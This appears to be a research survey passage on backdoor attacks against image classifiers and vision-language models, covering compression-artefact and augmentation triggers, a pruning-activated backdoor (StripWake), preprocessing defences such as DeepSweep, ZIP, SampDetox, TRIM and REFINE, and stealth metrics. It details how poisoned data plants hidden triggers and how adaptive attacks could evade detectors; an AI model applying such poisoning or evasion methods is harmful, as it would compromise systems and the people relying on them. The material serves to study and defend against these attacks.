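Lossy compression leaves artefacts, small differences between the decoded picture and the original. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used these artefacts as the entire trigger. The attacker saves some training images as JPEG files and changes their labels, which takes no special software and no control of training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the images poisoned. With about 50 poisoned images at JPEG quality 30, it still succeeded nearly every time.

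Lower compression quality leaves stronger artefacts, which make the attack more effective but are also easier to see. Clean-label attacks, which change no labels, also worked. Success on CIFAR-10 was again close to 100% when a tenth of the target-class images were compressed at quality 30.

The artefacts of one codec sometimes activated a backdoor made with another. A CIFAR-10 network trained on WebP artefacts responded to JPEG 92% of the time, but one trained on JPEG artefacts responded to WebP only 41% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that WebP's fainter artefacts are harder to learn, so a network that has learned them can also detect JPEG's stronger ones. On traffic signs, networks trained on either codec's artefacts responded to the other's at least 97% of the time.

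In *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024) optimised the compression step together with the network's training, so that the network learned to activate the backdoor in response to JPEG compression. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, they report that the attack resisted denoising operations, which can disable other invisible triggers.

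Such a backdoor may be hard to hide. Phones and websites routinely save pictures as JPEGs, and a network that treats JPEG artefacts as a trigger would assign many of these harmless pictures to the target class. Yang and colleagues measured their clean accuracy of 96% on uncompressed CIFAR-10 test images.

### Why the trigger fails when every image has artefacts

A feature can act as a trigger only if it helps the network predict the target label. Suppose an attacker poisons 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, taken evenly from the ten classes, and relabels them all as "bird". If only these images are JPEGs, then:

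- 100% of the images with artefacts have the label "bird";
- 10% of the images without artefacts (4,750 of 47,500) have that label.

The artefacts then perfectly predict the label "bird". If a website compresses the whole collection in the same way, all 50,000 images have artefacts, and 7,250 of them, or 14.5%, are labelled "bird". That is the share of birds in the training set, so the artefacts no longer help to predict the label, and the poisoned horses and trucks become ordinary labelling mistakes.

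This is why the two artefact attacks did so poorly when Li, Chen and Chen put all the images through the same codec. Their success rates were still above the 10% expected by chance, possibly because the poisoned images had been compressed twice and the clean ones once. Networks can detect this difference. The face photographs Yang and colleagues used were already JPEGs, and compressing some of them again produced a backdoor that worked 100% of the time.

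The Compression-Adapted Attack spreads bits unevenly within poisoned images, so they still differ from clean ones after passing through the same codec.

### Augmentation code as the source of the trigger

In the simplest attack in *Augmentation Backdoors*, the attacker's augmentation program applies a particular transformation to a random share of the images and changes their labels to the target class, so the transformation becomes the trigger. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in per cent and the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

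| Trigger | CIFAR-10 success | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the image upside down | 98.7 | −2.0 | 91.9 | −3.2 |
| Rotating it by 45 degrees | 100 | +0.2 | 100 | −0.7 |
| Inverting its colours | 99.0 | −0.4 | 95.9 | −0.6 |
| Blurring it | 100 | −0.1 | 100 | −0.7 |

The changed labels could expose this version, so the researchers also built two that don't change labels. One uses an image generator that sometimes produces a picture of a different class with a trigger on it. This hides the backdoor in the generator's weights, where reading the code would not reveal it, but it lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images much more. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time at best, and clean accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 83.3%.

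The other version uses AugMix, a method that blends several random alterations of an image. The malicious program chooses the settings so that the augmented images push the network's weights in nearly the same direction as images with a real trigger would. *Sleeper Agent* matches gradients in a similar way, but it alters the pixels directly, whereas this program only chooses among alterations that AugMix could produce by chance. The program has to train a stand-in network alongside the victim's, which takes noticeable time. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 4 to 5 points.

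The researchers argue that augmentations applied after the malicious one would not remove the trigger. This is plausible for the flips and shifts they tested, since an upside-down picture is still upside down after a left-right flip. It is less likely if the victim's other augmentations include the transformation used as the trigger. If the trigger were a 45-degree rotation, for example, training on many correctly labeled images rotated by 45 degrees would teach the network that the rotation doesn't reliably predict the target class.

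### A backdoor that token pruning activates

The newest version of this idea uses processing inside the model. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures or answer questions about them, converts an image into a sequence of visual tokens, each representing a small area. A component called the connector passes these tokens to a language model. Operators often discard most of the tokens to save computation, and software from Nvidia and Intel includes this visual-token pruning as an option.

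*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested how pruning image tokens affects ordinary triggers in LLaVA-1.5, keeping 64 tokens per image. In a captioning task, a visible patch still worked at least 99% of the time with all seven pruning methods, and ISSBA worked 71% to 99% of the time. But in a question-answering task, one pruning method cut ISSBA's success rate to 15%.

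Their own attack, StripWake, works only when pruning is on. Pruning methods tend to keep the tokens that stand out, and these include the trigger's. If the trigger occupies a set of tokens T, its share of the visual input changes as follows:

before pruning: |T| / N

after pruning: |T ∩ kept tokens| / k

LLaVA-1.5 originally produces N = 576 tokens, so a trigger that covers 5% of the image occupies about 29 of them. If only k = 64 tokens are kept and all 29 are among them, the trigger's share of the tokens rises from 5% to 45%.

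The attacker retrains the connector and publishes the model without knowing which pruning method its users will choose. Training includes each picture with and without the trigger, and with and without pruning. The model learns to produce the attacker's phrase only when the trigger and pruning occur together.

In the captioning task, the trigger worked 0.3% of the time when all the tokens were present and between 92.6% and 99.8% of the time when some were pruned, depending on the pruning method. None of the seven methods was used in training, but the attacker had trained on many random kinds of pruning. When Zhang and colleagues removed this variety, the success rate with methods that prune inside the language model fell from 99.7% to 33.1%. The attack therefore worked on unfamiliar methods largely because it had been trained on a wide range of pruning.

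They also found that without clean, pruned pictures in the training data, the model treated pruning alone as the trigger and produced the attacker's phrase for harmless images. This is the problem that Li and colleagues had guarded against with ShrinkPad.

In the question-answering task, the attacked model's accuracy on clean images with all tokens present was 73.3%, slightly lower than the figure of about 76% for models with ordinary backdoors. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make the backdoor reliable with pruning and keep it inactive without pruning, but 0.5% was not.

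A defender who inspects the model without token pruning is unlikely to find the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured how well six detection methods separated backdoored from harmless cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.67 without pruning and from 0.60 to 0.89 with it, so they recommend inspecting models under the same compression operators will use. Removing the backdoor was harder than detecting it. The attack still worked 53% of the time after the model was trained further on clean, pruned images.

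## Preprocessing inputs at test time as a defence

An operator who suspects that a classifier has a backdoor can try to disable any trigger by processing every image before classification. The operator doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which images carry it, so the processing has to change an unknown pattern enough to stop it working while leaving ordinary images easy to recognise.

Preprocessing may stop the model from giving a triggered image the attacker's label, but the model can still misclassify it, so some researchers also report poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly after processing. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, tested ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 images with a picture blended into them as the trigger. The attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 2.3%, but poisoned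 accuracy was only 40%.

Some defences need the network's weights and clean images. Black-box defences need only the ability to submit images and read the predictions, which is usually all the access that customers of an online classification service have.

### Searching 71 transformations

In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched systematically for processing that breaks triggers. Of the 71 functions in their library, 22 move or drop pixels, 16 compress the image or reduce its shades, and 27 add noise or alter the colour channels. The other 6 come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network that has no backdoor.

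They collected eight attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and celebrity faces, and used three of them for the search:

1. Apply each function to clean and triggered images, and discard it unless accuracy stays above 70% for all three attacks.
2. Keep the six remaining functions that lower attack success the most.
3. Transform 10,000 clean images with all six functions and train the backdoored network on them for five passes. This short extra training is called fine-tuning.
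4. Try every combination of the six functions on incoming images, and keep the one that lowers attack success the most on the fine-tuned network.

The combination chosen for incoming images consists of two median filters, one of which works on a shrunken copy, and a function that randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image. No single function was enough, as the best one cut the average success rate of the three attacks on the original networks only from 98.8% to 58.3%.

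The full defence reduced the average success rate of the eight attacks from 0.954 to 0.053, and average accuracy from 0.907 to 0.831. With ShrinkPad-4 alone, the average success rate was 0.502 and accuracy was 0.837. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trigger and dataset | No defence | ShrinkPad-4 | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Watermark, faces | 100 | 99.5 | 1.0 |
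| Coloured corner square, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Coloured corner square, faces | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| White corner square, traffic signs | 98.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| White corner square, several target classes, CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Faint optimised noise, CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 73.5 | 18.0 |
| Optimised corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 8.0 |

ShrinkPad-4 worked well against the plain squares but did almost nothing against the watermarks, which cover the whole image and mostly overlap their old position after a small shift. It also failed against the optimised corner pattern, so knowing a trigger's location is not enough to predict whether moving it will help.

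Each rate was measured on only 200 images, so a 4% success rate means 8 images, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Chance could explain the small difference in average accuracy between DeepSweep and ShrinkPad-4, but the difference in attack success is far too large for that.

Choosing the best of many combinations on so few images could also make the result look better than it is. However, the five attacks left out of the search succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% for the three used in it. Most of those five attacks use squares or watermarks, so they are a weak test of protection against new kinds of trigger.

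### Why fine-tuning and preprocessing work better together

Qiu and colleagues also tested parts of the defence separately. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent.

| Defence | Faint noise, CIFAR-10 | Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six functions on inputs | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
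| Fine-tuning only | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning, six functions on inputs | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, three functions on inputs | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Preprocessing alone sharply lowers accuracy because the network was not trained on such distorted images. Fine-tuning the network to recognise them raised accuracy by 16 to 44 points with the same six functions applied to the inputs, so the operator can distort images heavily and lose much less accuracy.

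Fine-tuning alone is unreliable because the clean images contain no triggers, so training on them doesn't directly teach the network to ignore one. Fine-tuning removed the watermark backdoor from the face network, but the coloured-square trigger still worked 100% of the time on the same dataset. Adding the three functions at test time cut that rate to 1.5%.

Even the full DeepSweep defence lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.6 points on average, and an operator applies it to every image. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images carry a trigger, then going by the averages, DeepSweep would stop about 9 attacks and cause about 760 extra mistakes on clean images. In that case, the defence is worthwhile only if one successful attack does at least as much harm as about 84 ordinary mistakes.

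Qiu and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attack. They argue that the random transformations make it hard for an attacker to prepare, and suggest switching at random between several sets of functions. But attackers have already made triggers survive random flips and shrinking by applying those transformations during training, so randomness alone is weak protection.

### Rebuilding the picture

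A defence can use a generative model to damage the trigger and then repair the photograph. *Mask and Restore* (2023) describes BDMAE, a black-box defence that uses a masked autoencoder. BDMAE looks for the trigger, hides the suspected region and fills it in with the autoencoder.

Hiding the region that contains the trigger works well against local triggers but usually fails against global ones, which have no single region to hide. When Shi and colleagues tested one such defence, BDMAE, on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate of a corner patch from 99.98% to 1.12%, but that of a blended picture only from 99.96% to 99.88%.

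Their own method, ZIP, treats the whole image. It blurs the image by averaging blocks of pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it also uses a greyscale copy. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps, then restores the lost detail. If A is the averaging step and A† enlarges the result to the original size, any image x splits into two parts:

x = A†A x + (x − A†A x)

ZIP blurs the incoming image and has a diffusion model recreate the detail that blurring removed. The model learned from ordinary pictures, so it should not recreate a trigger. In the last steps of generation, ZIP relies less on the blurred image, which may still contain some of the trigger.

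For a clean image x with an added trigger p, Shi and colleagues show that the basic version of ZIP produces:

purified image = x + A†A p + a small error

The blurred trigger, A†A p, remains, so ZIP removes the trigger's fine detail but leaves its broad shapes and overall colour. A uniform colour shift should largely survive ZIP.

The table shows how blur strength affects ZIP on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 256 by 256 pixels. It gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent. The physical-world attack is trained on randomly flipped and shrunken triggers.

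| Blocks averaged | Corner patch | Blended picture | Physical-world attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 84.1 / 7.6 | 84.1 / 26.1 | 90.2 / 22.9 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 82.8 / 7.2 | 81.4 / 8.4 | 87.3 / 10.9 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 72.4 / 13.4 | 71.0 / 7.7 | 76.6 / 19.4 |

The main results use 2-by-2 blocks for the corner patch and 4-by-4 blocks for the other two attacks. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't match the block size to it, but using 4-by-4 blocks for all three would have given almost the same averages, about 84% accuracy and 9% attack success.

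Repairing the image with the diffusion model clearly helped, since blurring without it left the average attack success rate at 42.8%, with 81.8% accuracy. ShrinkPad raised the success rate of the physical-world attack from 72.9% to 96.8%, probably because that network had learned to recognise shrunken triggers.

An attacker who knows about ZIP can exploit the blurred trigger it leaves behind. Shi and colleagues consider an attacker who purifies triggered images with ZIP and uses them as poisoned training data, so that the network learns to respond to the blurred trigger.

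Later work found ZIP less reliable. *BadToken* (2025) tested it on the vision-language model LLaVA and found that recognisable triggers, especially patches, remained after purification. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way, and proposes removing different types of trigger one after another. *Lite-BD* (2026) returns to simpler image transformations and applies them in several stages.

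### Matching the noise to the trigger

In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) first measured how much random noise different triggers can withstand. They mixed noise into triggered CIFAR-10 images from ten attacks, recorded how much it took to change the prediction, and measured the triggers' visibility with the similarity score SSIM. Triggers with low visibility failed under light noise, and every trigger that withstood strong noise was highly visible.

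A more visible trigger does not always withstand more noise. In one example, a corner patch withstood about as much noise as WaNet's warp, although its visibility score was nine times as high. SSIM is also only a proxy for human judgement.

SampDetox uses this pattern in two stages:

1. Add light noise to the whole image and remove it with a diffusion model. This should destroy faint triggers.
2. Compare the result with the original image. Add strong noise where they differ most, since a visible trigger is likely to be there, and remove that noise with the diffusion model too.

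The next table shows the effect of the first stage alone, averaged over five faint triggers. All figures are percentages except the number of noise steps.

| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1 | 62.5 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 1.7 |

Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 reduced attack success by 26 points and accuracy by less than 2. Another 20 steps reduced accuracy by 8 points and gave no further protection. The best setting is therefore the weakest one that breaks the trigger, but an operator who has never seen the trigger can't measure which setting that is.

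ISSBA, one of the five faint triggers, hides a text string in each image. The first stage, which adds light noise and then denoises the image, cut the success of this version of ISSBA from 96.0% to 1.6%.

Yang and colleagues compared both stages of SampDetox with BDMAE and ZIP on all ten attacks. These are the averages, in per cent.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 97.9 |
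| BDMAE | 86.5 | 42.0 |
| ZIP | 86.3 | 8.8 |
| SampDetox | 88.6 | 3.6 |

The hardest trigger for SampDetox was a wave pattern across the whole image. After this defence, the trigger still succeeded 11.0% of the time, and the network correctly classified only 65.1% of the images that carried it. A strong global pattern, though easy to see, is hard to remove without damaging the photograph.

Speed also matters for a defence that runs on every image. With a faster sampling method, SampDetox and the classifier together took 0.065 seconds per image, compared with 0.044 for the classifier alone. ZIP took 0.35 seconds with the same faster method and 13.9 without it.

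### Replacing only the suspicious regions

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a black-box method that tries to leave most of the image untouched. TRIM uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide the image into regions. It then fills in one region at a time and marks that region as suspicious if the classifier's prediction changes. Finally, it fills in all the suspicious regions of the original image together.

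Removing the main object would also change the prediction, so TRIM skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image. It stores the regions it has checked, which saves time when similar ones appear in later images.

The table gives averages over five attacks, in per cent. ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet-10 accuracy | ImageNet-10 success |
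|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| ShrinkPad | 73.3 | 8.8 | 63.0 | 38.4 |
| ZIP | 80.2 | 35.2 | 61.5 | 42.6 |
| TRIM | 85.8 | 3.8 | 76.8 | 5.1 |

These averages include a blended trigger, which TRIM reduced to about 6% on both datasets, a surprising result for a method that replaces small regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in this comparison as 3 by 3 pixels, so the blended one may have been a faint patch rather than a pattern over the whole image.

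TRIM was least effective against triggers that a network generates separately for each image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. These triggers rarely resemble the regions TRIM has stored, and they are harder to isolate.

TRIM also depends heavily on its settings. In a test with a 24-by-24-pixel patch, clean accuracy was 79.1% without a defence and 78.5% with TRIM when it could replace only small regions. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when TRIM could replace regions of up to half the image, presumably because it often removed the object itself. Other settings lowered accuracy to as low as 24.9%. These results don't support Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's claim that the method is robust across a wide range of settings.

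With its most detailed reconstruction, TRIM takes about 7 seconds for each ImageNet-10 image. Simpler components are much faster.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test TRIM against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method could add several copies of a trigger, each strong enough to activate the backdoor on its own. Filling in one copy would then leave the prediction unchanged, so TRIM would not mark it. They acknowledge a similar problem when one trigger is stronger than another, although TRIM cut the attack's success rate to 3.5% in their test with two triggers.

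### Why stronger processing costs accuracy

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests ShrinkPad and BDMAE at different strengths against a corner-patch trigger on CIFAR-10, varying how much ShrinkPad shrinks the image and how much of it BDMAE hides. Strengthening either defence lowered both attack success and clean accuracy.

They attribute this to the defender not knowing which features belong to the trigger. The defence therefore has to change all of them, including those that identify the object. Their plots of the network's internal features show clean images moving further from their usual positions as the processing becomes stronger.

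They also offer a theorem:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K × W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here x is an image, x̃ is its processed version, F gives the network's probabilities for the K classes, and α measures how strongly x̃ depends on x. μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the network's features, the scores it converts into probabilities, before and after the image is processed. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the features would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

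For a triggered image, the output F(x) gives the attacker's label. The theorem implies that processing the image can't change this output much if it barely changes the features. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing defences fail because they preserve the features to protect accuracy.

REFINE aims to raise the upper bound on how much the output can change, but a higher bound only allows a larger change and doesn't guarantee one. Even if the features of a triggered image change a lot, the classifier could still give the attacker's label or another wrong one. The theorem also doesn't show that a defence can change triggered images a lot while changing clean ones only a little.

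As stated, the theorem is also false in some cases. Suppose half the images in a collection are dogs and half are cats, and the processing replaces each dog with a random cat and each cat with a random dog. The collection has the same distribution afterwards, so W₁ is zero. Since α is only 2, the bound is also zero, but every prediction changes.

The proof is wrong because W₁ doesn't depend on which processed image came from which original. The proof treats the classes whose probabilities change most as fixed, but they differ between pairs of images. It is still true that the average change in the output can't exceed the average change in the features of the individual images, which supports the same intuition about mild processing.

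### Changing what the outputs mean

REFINE tries to avoid the trade-off by shuffling the model's labels, so that the output "ship" might stand for "bird". The defender then trains an autoencoder to redraw every image before it reaches the model. For a photograph of a bird, the autoencoder has to produce an image that the model classifies as a ship, so it no longer needs to preserve the features of a bird.

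The defender needs clean images but not their labels, because the model's original predictions serve as labels. A second training objective makes redrawn images more alike within a class and less alike between classes. The model's weights stay the same.

Chen and colleagues compared REFINE with other defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The table gives, as percentages, the success rates for five of the attacks and the average accuracy over all seven.

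| Attack | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 13.4 | 3.2 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| Blended picture | 5.9 | 84.8 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| WaNet's warp | 34.8 | 99.9 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Rotation of the image | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 1.2 |
| Clean-label patch | 9.6 | 4.6 | 90.1 | 0.8 |
| Average clean accuracy | 85.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 90.5 |

Average accuracy without a defence was 91.9%. On 50 ImageNet classes, REFINE kept attack success below 3%, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points for every attack except the physical-world one, where it fell by 4.5 points.

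The rotation trigger shows a limit of methods that clean the image. It adds no foreign pattern for ZIP and BDMAE to erase, and ShrinkPad doesn't turn the image upright.

ZIP's results against the clean-label attack vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues measured 90.1% and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy 88.2%, but Yang and colleagues measured only 2.1%. The experiments used different networks and may have used different triggers or settings, so a single figure is weak evidence of how ZIP performs against clean-label attacks in general.

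The shuffled labels also make REFINE's attack success rates harder to interpret. If the attacker's target is "bird" and the trigger survives the autoencoder, the model still outputs "bird", but that output now stands for another class, such as "frog". The image gets a wrong label, but the attack counts as a failure because the label isn't "bird".

When Chen and colleagues left out the shuffle, six of the seven attacks succeeded between 63% and 99.5% of the time. With the shuffle, none succeeded more than 2% of the time. The shuffle may have let the autoencoder destroy the triggers, or it may have made the triggers change predictions to other labels. Poisoned accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, but it is missing from the main comparison.

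REFINE resisted an adaptive attack in which the attacker trained the backdoored model together with a simulated copy of the defence, hoping the real defence would have little effect. The attack success rate was only 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on ImageNet. The extra training also lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5%, which could make a buyer suspicious.

One reason for this result is that the defender chooses the shuffle afterwards. With ten classes, there are 1,334,961 ways to give every output a new meaning, so the attacker can't expect to guess the right one. But the attack described did not directly train the trigger to survive redrawing, and an attack that did would be a harder test.

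### Using the trigger's survival to detect it

A defender can also use a trigger's resistance to processing as evidence of its presence. Abbasi and colleagues describe TeCo, a detector that checks how consistently a model's predictions hold up under controlled corruptions such as noise, blur and compression.

TeCo applies several types of corruption to an image at increasing strength and records how strong each type must be before the predicted label changes. A clean photograph tends to lose its label at similar strengths for most types, whereas a triggered image often keeps the attacker's label under some corruptions and loses it at low strength under others. For example, a corner patch can still produce the attacker's label under noise that makes the network misclassify most clean photographs.

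Suppose each corruption is applied at five strengths. A clean image might keep its predicted label for 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 strengths of noise, brightness, contrast, blur and JPEG compression, respectively. A triggered image might keep its label for 5, 5, 5, 1 and 2. The standard deviation of these counts is 0.5 for the clean image and 1.7 for the triggered one, so a threshold between those values would separate them. The detector needs only the predicted labels, not the model's weights.

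A detector passes the images it accepts to the classifier unaltered, so accuracy on them doesn't fall, but the operator has to deal with false alarms and run the model many times per image. Shi and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and purifying only the images it flags. On Imagenette, purifying with ZIP lowered accuracy by about 3 points, or about 300 extra mistakes in 10,000 clean images. If a detector flagged 5% of those images at random, purifying only them would cause about 15 extra mistakes.

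Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers that adapt to each image or resist transformations can evade defences of this kind. TeCo relies on a trigger surviving some corruptions better than others, so an attacker could evade it by training the backdoor to fail at about the same strength under every corruption. A trigger that survived every corruption at every strength would also show no variation, but a label that never changed, even when the image was barely recognisable, would itself be suspicious.

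## The trade-off among stealth, robustness and attack success

Attackers want a trigger that people don't notice, that survives processing and that works nearly every time, but these aims tend to conflict. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) observes that surviving steps such as JPEG compression and resizing "seems incompatible" with a trigger that can change an image by no more than a small fixed amount. How severe the conflict looks depends partly on how researchers measure each aim.

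### Measuring stealth

Most papers score stealth by comparing each image with its triggered copy. The simplest score is PSNR, which depends only on the root-mean-square pixel error. At 40 decibels (dB), that error is 2.55 grey levels, and halving a trigger's strength adds 6 dB.

PSNR does not depend on where the changes are or what pattern they form. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured a PSNR of 25 dB for a patch of fixed size on images 32 pixels wide, and 33 dB on images 80 pixels wide. The same scaling would give about 42 dB on an image 224 pixels wide, although the patch would contrast with its surroundings just as sharply.

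SSIM compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. In each window, it uses the mean brightness of the two versions (μ and μ′), their variances (v and v′) and their covariance (s):

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [ (μ² + μ′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂) ]

An SSIM of 1 means the images are identical. The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 255-level images. Suppose a checkerboard pattern alternately raises and lowers pixels by 2.55 levels. On plain grey, SSIM is 58.5/65, or 0.90. On a texture with a standard deviation of 20 levels, it is 0.99. PSNR is 40 dB in both cases, so SSIM better reflects how texture hides small changes. But SSIM barely responds to a uniform change in brightness. Adding 2.55 levels to every pixel of a mid-grey area gives a score above 0.999.

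LPIPS passes two images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their features at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no measured difference. LPIPS can detect changes in texture and shape that pixel differences miss, but its scores depend on which features the network learned to detect.

The table gives all three scores from Tajalli and colleagues for Imagenette, whose images they shrank to 80 by 80 pixels. Grond is a clean-label attack with a faint, optimised trigger.

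| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| Blended picture | 20.0 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| Faint optimised pattern (Grond) | 31.6 | 0.882 | 0.048 |
| Optimised noise (Narcissus), test images | 15.0 | 0.615 | 0.428 |

The opaque patch and the warp have the same SSIM and almost the same LPIPS, though the patch is much easier to spot. Both scores average over the whole image, and the patch covers very little of it. The patch also does better than Grond's trigger on SSIM and worse on PSNR, so a researcher could call either one stealthier by choosing which score to report.

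*IU* (2026), which presents an attack with many target classes, reports a similar disagreement among PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. An earlier attack's triggers had a PSNR of about 19 dB. IU's triggers with a PSNR of 26 or 28 dB scored no better than the earlier ones on SSIM or LPIPS, and only those above 30 dB scored better on all three.

Measured stealth also depends on which images researchers score. Narcissus uses a trigger three times as strong at test time as in training, so its PSNR on Imagenette drops from 24.2 dB for the training images to 15.0 dB for the test images. The training figure is relevant to someone checking the training set, and the test figure to someone monitoring the deployed model's inputs.

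Human tests measure visibility more directly. Researchers can show people equal numbers of clean and triggered images and ask which look altered. If the trigger is invisible, about half the answers will be right. But with only 100 answers, guessing alone often produces scores between 40% and 60%, so a small test can miss a faintly visible trigger. Results also depend on the screen, the viewing time and whether people see the original image alongside.

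### Measuring robustness and attack success

Attack success here means the success rate on triggered images that have not been processed. Robustness to transformations depends on how strong the processing is, so it is described by a curve rather than a single number.

Testing an attack at only one preprocessing strength can be misleading. *PASTA* (2026) describes an attack on vision transformers and tests it with Gaussian filters of two sizes. On a subset of ImageNet, a stronger version of the attack succeeded 99.61% of the time after a 3-by-3 filter and 3.91% after a 5-by-5 filter. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 99.9% and 71.77%. A test with only the smaller filter would have made the attack look almost perfectly robust on both datasets.

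The range of processing strengths needs a limit, because a defender can't use processing that ruins the classifier. One reasonable summary is the lowest attack success rate over all strengths that reduce clean accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar 5% limit when testing whether pruning removes a backdoor.

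Even a full curve covers only the transformations that researchers tried. Damage to the images can also inflate the success rate, as in the noise tests on corner patches. Testing processed images without the trigger would reveal this.

A high attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor caused the misclassifications. In the attack by Eggen and colleagues, the attacker edits a finished model's weights to amplify a direction that separates two classes, then optimises a faint pattern that pushes images along that direction. On a vision transformer, the pattern made the backdoored model classify cars as trucks 95% of the time, but it also worked 91% of the time on the clean model. On a ResNet-18, a pattern for misclassifying ships as trucks worked 93% of the time with the backdoor and 33% without it. The backdoor therefore added 4 percentage points on the vision transformer and 60 on the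 ResNet-18.

Success can also vary between training runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet five times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, and its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

### An illustration with two patterns at 40 dB

In a simple model that does not describe a real attack, two wave patterns each have a PSNR of 40 dB, which means a root-mean-square pixel change of 2.55 levels. One pattern repeats every 2 pixels and the other every 32. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 keeps under 1% of the fine pattern's amplitude and about 98% of the smooth one's, leaving changes of about 0.02 and 2.5 levels.

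Suppose a network has learned a fine trigger and a smooth trigger from sharp images, and responds to each in proportion to its strength. Blurring the test images would then disable the fine trigger but hardly affect the smooth one, even though the two are equally stealthy as measured by PSNR.

It is less clear whether the smooth pattern is more visible than the fine one. On plain grey, its SSIM is about 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the fine pattern, so it is less visible by that measure. But the brightness steps in JPEG's example tables suggest that people tolerate about eight times as much error in the finest detail as in a broad wave, which would make the smooth pattern more visible.

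On that rough scale, the smooth pattern would have to shrink to about 0.3 levels to be as hard to see as the fine one. The blur alone would still leave more of it than of the fine pattern, but its peaks would be below half a level, so it would disappear before the blur, when software rounded the pixels to whole numbers.

The smooth pattern is also harder to learn, because photographs vary much more at low frequencies. If that variation follows the inverse-square rule that Zeng and colleagues noted, its typical amplitude is 16 times as large at the smooth pattern's frequency as at the fine pattern's. The smooth pattern would need a strength of about 41 levels to stand out as clearly as the fine one, which would lower its PSNR to 16 dB and make it easy to see.

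For the same reason, a smooth pattern can be harder for software to detect. This is not always true, since a frequency detector found coarse squares of uneven compression more easily than small ones.

Real attackers do better than this model suggests. Jiang and colleagues' colour shift has a frequency of zero, yet it stayed within their limits on visible change and nearly always worked. The model leaves out the number of poisoned images. With enough of them, a network can learn a pattern that stands out only slightly.

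### A law or a tendency?

The trade-off is nearly unavoidable for a fixed pattern, because the attacker can adjust only its strength. A weaker pattern is less visible but harder for the network to detect, both before and after processing. *IU* reports this relationship for its own trigger, whose success rate fell as PSNR rose.

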